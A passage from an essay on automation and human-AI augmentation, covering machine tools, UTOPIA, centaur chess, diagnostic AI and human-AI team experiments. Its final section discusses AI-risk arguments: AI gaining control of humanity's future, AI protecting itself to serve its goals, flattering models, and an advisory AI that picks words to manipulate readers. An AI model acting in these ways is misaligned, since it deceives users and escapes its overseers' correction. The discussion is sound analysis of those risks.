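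Noble's own evidence partly supports Smith's complaint. GE's system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which alarmed people who ran machine shops, and it introduced small errors in both recording and playback. GE offered it only to machine builders, so many workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it. Holmes said thirty years later that "no one wanted it", and many of the remarks about control were also recalled long afterward.

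Still, numerical control in the early 1950s was more complicated and more expensive than record-playback, and it got the money to fix its faults. This is the most convincing part of Noble's case, and it shows that record-playback deserved a longer trial, though not that it would have beaten numerical control. Smaller American firms kept working on record-playback, and a system from 1958 could play a recording back at four times the original speed, but those firms disappeared. Meanwhile, computers became cheaper, which steadily reduced the main disadvantage of numerical control. A written program is also easier to alter than a recording when a part's design changes.

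For ordinary parts, engineers around 1950 probably had two workable designs but finished only one. The method of recording motions survived in robotics, where Noble says it was dominant until shortly before he wrote. Engineers also had choices within numerical control. By 1972, 90% of Japanese machines used a simpler and cheaper kind of motor control, which American firms had mostly avoided because of the precedent set by MIT and the Air Force.

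### Who did the programming

Evidence on how record-playback affected machinists is thin. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that British machinists kept control of the work and their old pay scale where employers used record-playback or other manual programming methods. But he found only six record-playback machines, and he expected most firms to move control of the work to a planning department eventually.

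Numerical control did not determine who would write the programs, either. In an exchange with James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die systems company in Michigan, objected that the aerospace firms Noble had studied owned fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. He accepted that those firms had separated programming from cutting, but wrote that elsewhere numerical control was used mainly by job shops, small workshops that make parts to order, and that it raised skills. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book favourably, agreed that Noble had exaggerated how inevitably automation deskills people.

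Kuttner had a commercial interest in saying so, but survey evidence partly supports him. Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) used a 1986–87 survey of production managers in 21 American industries to compare plants that let machinists program with plants that did not. The technology and the product market did not determine the choice by themselves. Small plants owned by small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity to program. By then many machines had their own computers, so machinists could write or correct programs at the machine, which had been hard when programming required a mainframe in another building.

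*Productivity and Information Technology* (1994), Kelley's later study of 584 plants, found that programmable machines worked most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming, and that unionised plants were more efficient than non-union ones. The study does not prove that sharing the programming caused the gain, because well-run plants may have been more willing to trust their machinists. But it is evidence against the view that managers had to take programming away from machinists to make the machines profitable.

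Evidence from West Germany supports the same conclusion. In the early 1980s Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared matched British and West German factories that used much the same computer-controlled machine tools. The German firms more often left programming to the shop floor, while the British firms tended to give it to a separate planning department. Most German machinists had served a formal apprenticeship, and many of their supervisors and technicians had done the same training, so letting the machinists program was a smaller change.

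In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment similarly found, in *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, that nothing inherent in the technology dictated a single way of organising work. Numerical control required somebody to write instructions before the cutting started, and it made a machinist's feel for the handwheel less valuable. But employers decided whether the machinist would write those instructions, and they could change that decision later without buying a different machine.

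### Newspaper software designed with a union

American machinists were not involved in either design. GE's engineers cut the parts for their recordings themselves, and Holmes recalled that they never told the union about the project. Scandinavian unions wanted to be involved much earlier in the design process. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn traces this tradition to the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's work with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union. In the 1970s, unions and researchers in Norway, Denmark and Sweden ran several projects to help workers negotiate over new computer systems. They found that by the time a system was on sale, its design often left little to negotiate about.

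The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore set out to design its own system. Computers were taking over typesetting and page make-up (arranging text, headlines and pictures on a newspaper page), and in Britain and the United States the graphic trades looked close to extinction. The union's project with Swedish and Danish researchers, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1985, with final work in 1986. The name is an acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's perspective. Lundin (2005) reports in *Designing Democracy* that about fifteen people worked on UTOPIA. Most of the money came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute financed by a payroll tax on employers.

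Pelle Ehn, who led the project, and Morten Kyng called its approach a "tool perspective" in a 1984 paper that Kyng (1996) included in his doctoral thesis. In this perspective, skilled workers should control a computer program and use it in their craft, much as they had used knives and paste. A tool in this sense leaves the decisions to its user, and Ehn and Kyng contrasted this approach with designing a whole system and fitting people into it.

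Graphic workers could not say what they wanted from screens and laser printers they had never used, so the researchers built imitations. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and sequences of slides that stood in for a changing screen. The workers acted out making up a page with these and said what was missing or awkward. They also tried some of the tools on a real graphics workstation and used a box of cards to plan who would do which job. In 1983 the project published a list of requirements that local unions could use in bargaining.

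UTOPIA wrote specifications for a newspaper system that Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher, was already developing, and it studied a pilot version of the image-processing part in daily production at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The pilot shows that at least part of the design worked outside a laboratory. Neither Lundin nor Bødker and colleagues compare it with commercial systems on cost or speed, so whether it could have competed with them is unknown.

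Its effect on jobs is just as uncertain. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But a pilot at one newspaper cannot account for much of a national difference, and Sweden also had strong unions and a 1976 law that gave employees a say in company decisions.

### Why the software did not spread

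Part of the reason was political. The researchers warned at the time that poor cooperation between unions could end the project's hopes, since page make-up lay on the border between the work of graphic workers and that of journalists, who had separate unions. Bødker and colleagues add that managers opposed the union's proposed changes to work, while the union opposed the managers' proposed technology. Unions then lost influence, and high unemployment in the 1990s made workplace democracy a much lower priority for them.

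Cheap standard software was probably at least as important. In 1985 the American company Aldus released PageMaker, which let anyone with a Macintosh lay out a page. A union could no longer shape page make-up by influencing one Swedish supplier, because a newspaper could buy a mass-market program and adapt it a little. Some of the UTOPIA researchers met the same problem when they worked with Denmark's labour inspectorate, where they had to start from standard software that staff could adjust to local needs but not redesign.

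The methods spread much further than the program did. Developers around the world now test rough prototypes with users early, or at least say they should. Companies could adopt the cardboard mock-ups without giving workers any say over what the software was for. Bødker and colleagues admit that over the years they became more like designers than politicians, and concentrated on making work more rewarding through good relations with management.

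One union requirement did spread through the market. TCO, a confederation of Swedish white-collar unions, began to certify computer equipment that met its environmental standards. By 2000 more than 100 million people had equipment with a TCO label, though most of them didn't know a union was behind it. Manufacturers could sell the same compliant screen everywhere, and the label became a selling point. A rule about who does page make-up would have required much more of employers.

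Noble drew a similar lesson from machine tools. In his preface to the 2011 edition, he wrote that alternative designs can last only if relations between workers and employers change first, and that new technology cannot bring about that change on its own.

### The Scandinavian approach applied to AI

Researchers at Aarhus University, one of UTOPIA's original partners, now want to revive the approach for AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that the people who use an AI system or live with its results should help decide what it learns from, what counts as a good answer and when to hand a task over to it. They take "mutual learning" from the older projects, in which designers learn about the work while workers learn what the technology can do. They also ask designers to develop several possible futures with the people affected, and to treat AI as an instrument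 in human hands. (J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had argued for computers as partners or aids to thought in the 1960s.)

In one of their examples, Danish high-school teachers worked with researchers to design tools for literature lessons. Students label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, argue about the difficult ones and use the labels to train a language model. Several classes can pool their data to train a better model. The teachers decide what the exercise is for, and some have started to add new texts. Elmqvist and colleagues use the case to illustrate their principles and do not measure whether students learn more or whether teachers keep more control than they would with a commercial chatbot.

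Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reaches a related conclusion through economics. Suppose two firms buy the same AI. One sends its recommendations to supervisors, who then instruct the staff, and the other lets the staff question and override them. The paper represents the difference as

φ(*D*, *W*) = φ₀(*D*) × *g*(*W*, *H*)

where φ is the amount by which AI multiplies workers' output, *D* is the quantity of AI, *W* is the design of the workplace and *H* is the stock of workers' skills that AI can augment. *W* includes the interface, the division of tasks and the authority to decide. In the model, a better workplace raises output more when workers have more of these skills, so giving them more control is profitable only above a certain level of skill. Firms may still do too little of it, because other firms share some of the benefits.

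Espinal Maya calls decision authority the "binding constraint", partly because only 14 of the 120 papers reviewed deal with it directly. That gap in research does not show that authority is what holds firms back. The paper's own data, on 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020, link better management practices to more innovation, but they predate the spread of generative AI and use general management practices as a stand-in for workplace design. Kelley's finding about machinists is more direct evidence that letting workers control a programmable machine can go with higher efficiency, though it concerns a much simpler technology.

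The approach is hard to apply to the foundation models on which most AI products are built. A few companies train these large general models and many others adapt them, and training one can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no local group could take part in that training as graphic workers took part in UTOPIA, so they deal mostly with systems built on top of the models. They also cite research which found that most efforts to involve the public in AI come after developers have made the main design decisions. A newspaper can still let its page editors overrule an AI layout program, but the editors would have little say if the supplier replaced the underlying model with one that behaved differently.

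## People working with better machines, 1960–2026

The engineers who recorded machinists' movements and the researchers who designed page make-up software with graphic workers both assumed that workers had knowledge the machine lacked. Augmentation is easy to defend when that is true, but the person's role is less obvious once a machine does the whole task better. The American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider had already considered this problem in 1960, in the paper that did most to make partnership with computers a research goal.

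### Partnership as an interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae feed inside the fig. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. In this partnership, computers would take over that work, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, judged the results and handled the very unlikely situations that nobody had programmed for.

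Licklider also described a worse arrangement, which he suggested calling the "humanly extended machine". Engineers set out to automate a system completely, fall short, and leave the remaining work to people, who "are there more to help than to be helped".

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added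 that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether machines would later do that too.

In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed improving a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system. He therefore saw a better machine as a reason for people to learn new methods. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how much it slowed writing. His laboratory later built the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated on-screen editing, linked documents and video calls.

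Personal computers did much of what both men had asked for. But they were worse than people at nearly everything except calculating and storing and retrieving information, so we can learn about the interim Licklider described from their success, but little about what comes after it.

### Chess with a computer at the board

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the machine cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics.

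"Freestyle" tournaments then let teams combine people and programs however they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event with three ordinary computers, in a field that included grandmasters. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* attributes their win to knowing what to ask the machines and when to overrule them. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer on its own. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-computer teams, or "centaurs", consistently came top in the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, although the programs were already stronger than any human player.

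So for several years people could improve on a machine that would have beaten them easily, though it is less clear by how much. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move the program rated best. They took slightly less than half of the top places when performances were ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

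Nobody can say exactly when the human partner stopped helping, partly because that series of tournaments ended in 2008. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, the strongest players now draw nearly all their games. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a player who won a major event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, calls correspondence chess an early warning for other professions. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* disagrees, arguing that people still contribute, especially by researching openings with an engine. ChessBase sells chess databases, and the article promotes one. The draws could mean either that people add nothing or that every serious player adds about the same amount.

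Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the problem instead. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two proposed different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another program. Its score was the percentage of games it won plus half the percentage it drew.

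| Two partners of similar strength | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Manager that is itself a strong chess program | 48–50% |
| Manager trained only to recognise which partner to trust | 54% |
| Idealised manager that can simulate how the game will go | 80% |

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with successively stronger versions and left Maia unchanged. The two realistic managers still produced a gain after the first upgrade, but not after the second or third. The idealised manager produced a gain every time, using Maia's moves only sparingly. Some of Maia's moves were therefore still valuable, but neither realistic manager could identify them. Maia is a crude substitute for a person, who can also learn, set up the software or run several programs at once.

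People's contribution seems to have shifted to those other abilities. A 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues found that once tournament players used strong engines, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines began to matter. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) cites the study in a review of recent chess research, and describes a person who intervenes in a much stronger machine's moves as an "asymmetric error channel", meaning that the person has fewer and fewer chances to improve a move but still as many to make it worse.

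In 2018 the writer Gwern Branwen concluded much more broadly that, in any useful combination of person and machine, the person would become a liability within ten years (paraphrased by avturchin, 2018, in *Gwern about centaurs*). A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human work, has fixed rules, limited options and no hidden information. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalised from chess first, when centaurs were winning. That is a fair answer to Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't address the differences between chess and most human work.

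Professional chess players kept their careers because ordinary tournaments ban computer help during games. Kasparov points out in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that computers affect how well people play chess. He therefore rejects the usual comparison with footraces, which people still hold although cars are faster, because cars do not make anyone a better runner. A later experiment by Schut and colleagues, described by Ciancarini and Pareschi, supports his point. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, that did not appear in records of human games, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. A machine can therefore go on making people better at chess long after they can no longer improve its play. Whether anyone pays them to play depends on spectators and the rules,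 and few other occupations are protected by either.

### Radiologists after 2016

Medicine is a harder test because patients want the right diagnosis and mostly don't care about the contest. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

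Both periods have passed, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times the same year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

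The forecast failed partly because radiologists do more than read images. They also talk to patients and colleagues, decide which scan to order and carry out some procedures. Demand for scans has also kept growing, as demand for cloth did in the nineteenth century. Neither reason depends on anyone having designed AI to augment radiologists, and both could weaken.

MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that the design also matters. They separate automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, which do a job without supervision, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which are useful only to somebody with the relevant skill. One product can contain both kinds, but in any single task the AI either automates or collaborates. They think automation is sometimes better, as with lifts, which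 nobody needs to help steer. But they warn that a tool designed to automate a task it cannot quite do also makes a bad collaborator.

Autor and Manyika's main example is an experiment in which MIT researchers gave radiologists predictions from an AI tool called CheXpert. The tool on its own was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy fell when they used it, but the researchers, in the sentence quoted, say only that access to the predictions did not improve performance on average. Doctors often overrode the AI when it was confident, and often gave up their own better judgements when it was uncertain. CheXpert had no access to the medical histories and conversations that the doctors relied on, and it could not discuss a disagreement, so doctors could only accept or reject its estimate.

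Autor and Manyika also thought in August 2025 that AI would not be ready to fully automate expert work for most of the next decade. That forecast looks less likely to be right after the past year.

### Doctors against AI, and doctors with it

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results from a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Its makers tested it on simulated versions of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores.

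| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison with physicians is fairer than it was a year earlier. In the 2025 version of the test, the AI scored 85% and the physicians 19.9%, but the physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Allowing textbooks and online references raised their score by 14 percentage points but still left them 47 points behind. The physicians were also generalists working alone, and such cases normally go to specialists or teams. That probably explains some of the gap on the hard cases and less of it on ordinary emergencies.

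The study compares AI with physicians but does not include physicians who used the AI, so it cannot show whether a doctor working with MAI-DxO would score above 83%, between 36% and 83%, or exactly 83% by always accepting its answer. As EconoTimes describes it, Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston will not test this either, because the researchers intend to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

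Some studies cited as evidence about teams of doctors and AI did not test such teams. Autor and Manyika describe a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors reviewed suggestions from AI models and then did better than either doctors or AI alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the same research pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses made by people and machines. People and AI make systematically different errors, so the errors tend to cancel out when a formula combines the answers. This is good evidence that doctors still have knowledge that the AI models in the study lacked, but no doctor in the pool made the final diagnosis. Autor and Manyika also cite a study in Nature of AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, as a comparison between doctors with and without its help. The Nature paper actually compares primary-care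 doctors with AMIE working alone, and Microsoft's study makes the same kind of comparison with MAI-DxO.

A different Google study, by Daniel McDuff and colleagues and also published in Nature in 2025, did test doctors who used AI. The researchers gave 20 doctors difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The correct one was on the list about 34% of the time when doctors worked unaided, 44% when they could search the web and 52% when they also had the AI. The AI alone managed 59%, so the doctors did much better with its help but still not as well as the AI by itself.

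The best evidence from routine care is a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The system brought a large gain for patients and kept radiologists in charge of the diagnosis, but it also removed nearly half of their reading work. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

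### A hundred experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered every experiment they could find that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and 370 separate effects. Most of the AI in these experiments was far weaker than today's, so the averages describe older systems, but the pattern behind them may well still hold.

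They measured the effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
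| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over the better of the two "synergy", and found it mainly where the person was stronger than the AI. The positive figure for creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, even though many designers have relied on explanations to keep users in charge.

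One set of experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

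### When it pays to overrule the machine

Arithmetic shows why a weaker partner with the final say so often lowers the score. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80. Both are right in 74 cases, only the AI is right in 16, only the person is right in 6, and both are wrong in 4. The person sees the AI's answer and can replace it with their own.

Let *q* be the share of the 6 cases in which the person rightly overrides the AI, and *p* the share of the 16 in which they wrongly do so. The pair's number of correct answers is then

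90 + 6*q* − 16*p*

and the pair beats the AI only if 6*q* is greater than 16*p*. The person has to override the AI at least 2.7 times as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

| How the person overrides | *q* | *p* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Whenever they disagree | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| With moderate judgement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 89 |
| With good judgement | 0.5 | 0.1 | 91.4 |
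| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | 96 |

A person with moderate judgement, who is twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, gets nine more answers correct with the AI than without it, but one fewer than the AI would get alone. In the experiments, the pair most often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The radiologists who overrode CheXpert's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones were overriding right answers too often (*p* was too high) and wrong answers too rarely (*q* was too low).

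The threshold rises steeply as the machine improves. If the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases and the person is still right in 80, there might be 19 cases in which only the AI is right and one in which only the person is. To improve on the AI alone, the person would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and even perfect judgement would add only one correct answer per hundred. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this asymmetry in chess.

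The arithmetic leaves out a few things that favour the person. Two doctors who disagree sometimes reach a third diagnosis that neither had considered, so a doctor and an AI that could discuss a case might correctly diagnose some of the 4 cases that both get wrong. A person may also have information the AI lacks, such as how a patient looked when answering a question. That raises *q* without raising *p*, but only until someone gives the machine the same information. People also want things other than accuracy from a decision. A hospital might reasonably accept 89 correct diagnoses instead of 90 so that a doctor is answerable for each one, though it should know that this means one extra mistake per hundred patients.

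Giving people fewer cases to decide should reduce wrongful overrides. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The Swedish screening system worked partly this way, since the AI determined how many radiologists would look at each scan. If such systems spread, the best-performing kind of augmentation may leave people in their jobs but making a shrinking share of the decisions.

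Using AI can also erode the judgement people need to override it well. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Autor and Manyika describe a similar problem on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand at altitude stalled an aircraft that was otherwise working.

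Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows the aircraft's speed and direction in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying, and so stays in practice and doesn't have to take over suddenly if the display fails. They report that airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane. Both designs can land the plane, but the one that keeps the pilot flying does better because automatic landing is still imperfect. It would lose that advantage if an automatic system landed more smoothly than any pilot and never had to hand back control.

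## The second-species argument and the tool AI reply, 2012–2026

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to pursue goals that people don't want, with nobody able to correct it, like an autopilot that flies to the wrong place and never hands back control. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and divided it into premises that people can dispute separately.

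### Ngo's four premises

Ngo starts from the observation that people dominate the Earth because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only as far as people allow, though nobody had to hate them for this to happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he admits this is "very far from airtight logic".

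The comparison with gorillas makes it plausible that a large gap in ability leaves the weaker side's fate up to the stronger side. But it is a poor guide to what the stronger side will want, because gorillas had no part in forming human desires, whereas companies train their AI systems and can test them before release. Ngo treats ability and goals separately in his premises, and he thinks there is a significant chance that all four premises will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

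| Premise | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | Capability |
| 2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals | Design |
| 3. Their goals will conflict with what people want | Design, and whether engineers can produce the goals they intend |
| 4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future | Capability, and how people deploy and restrict the AIs |

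The second premise matters most to anyone who hopes to choose a design. Ngo treats agency as a set of abilities that come in degrees. An agent understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, and gives weight to effects that are far away or far in the future. It also sticks to one plan and adapts it when circumstances change. A satellite navigator has a little agency because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Another system might answer questions that no human can answer and still have almost no agency.

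Ngo suspects that intelligence does not automatically bring agency, which appears only if training rewards it. Human ancestors survived by acting on what they understood, so understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us, but a system that learns only to answer questions has no such history. But a system that learns in a complicated environment, particularly against rivals, does better if it plans far ahead. A company that wants an AI to run a business also needs one that considers results years away. Goals learned on small tasks may also grow in scope, just as some people care about events several centuries ahead even though evolution never rewarded anybody for doing so.

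Ngo is most confident in the first premise and least confident in the second, and he concedes that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on human analogies. If each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole argument. With invented figures of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the result is about 30%. If developers cut the second figure to 10% by building tools, the result would fall to about 5%, even if nobody learned anything new about making an agent's goals safe.

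That calculation leaves out the possibility that AIs gain power without seeking it, because people give it to them. Ngo mostly sets this possibility aside, but it is the one that building AI as a tool does least to prevent, because people can come to follow a program's advice by habit even if the program has no goals.

### How far AI resembles a species

Biologists usually define a species by which organisms can breed with one another, and AI systems do not breed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that the comparison carries over too much biology even as a figure of speech, and he lists differences between evolved and engineered systems.

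| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| How new individuals arise | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| What they learn from | Their own experience | Pooled training data |
| How knowledge passes on | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
| What counts as success | Reproduction | Fitness for a purpose |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

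AI differs most from any animal in that it can be copied, which makes the argument more worrying. A person needs about twenty years to become a competent engineer, but a copy of a trained model has all the original's skills as soon as it is running. Ngo expects copying, and copies learning from each other, to matter a lot in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. For now, the number of running copies can grow only as fast as people supply chips and electricity.

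Differences in how animals and AI systems are selected point the other way. Evolution kept the animals that survived and reproduced, so a drive to survive is built into them, but training keeps whatever improves a model's score on its tasks. A system might still come to protect itself as a means to another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any final goal. Drexler answers that this holds for open-ended goals about the distant future, and that self-preservation doesn't help a program whose whole task is to translate one document.

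Customers and companies also select between models, and their choices can spread traits that nobody intended. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one such trait, flattery, in his newsletter issue *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. The flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it, yet people rated those answers about 9% higher in quality. A company that trains its models on customer ratings will therefore tend to get models that flatter. This is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders have given some dogs flat faces that buyers like, even though these make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

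### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Eight years before Ngo's report, Holden Karnofsky argued that developers could leave agency out of AI. At the time he helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out safe goals for a superintelligent agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goals first. He proposed Google Maps as a better model. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only shows him the best one, and he can ignore it.

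Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as each working in two steps. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool then displays *A* with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries *A* out. In nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could do the same with AGI and not write the step that carries out *A*. He expected AGI to normally take the form of a tool.

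He also considered the objection that a tool would need to act to gather data, and replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that such a person would probably also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. Deep Blue could recommend a chess move, but its reason was a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not tell by reading it whether the protein would fold into the right shape. They would have to approve it on faith. (Scientists can now check a predicted shape with a second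 AI program, which means trusting that program, or in a laboratory, which takes time.)

Programmers might therefore tell the system to choose explanations that people understand and act on. Yudkowsky warned that the system would then select its words for their effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system only answers the question, but its answer is that death is certain and close. The patient then dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

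Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the user's approval. People notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the far larger number that don't. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but thought building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

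### AI services and Scientist AI

Drexler has a partial answer to the problem of manipulative advice, which depends on what the system tries to maximise. Let *V* be the value of the outcome and E its expected size. A system can choose the plan *a* that maximises

E[*V*, if people carry out *a*]

or it can choose the message *m* that maximises

E[*V*, if people read *m*].

Under the first rule, a plan scores no higher for being persuasive, because the calculation assumes people have already adopted it. The system would compare treatments for the disease and report the best. Under the second rule, a plan can also score higher by changing the reader's mind. Programmers can choose the first rule, though Drexler warns that competition may still favour advice people enjoy hearing, as it has favoured flattery. His rule also doesn't help anyone check a plan they can't understand.

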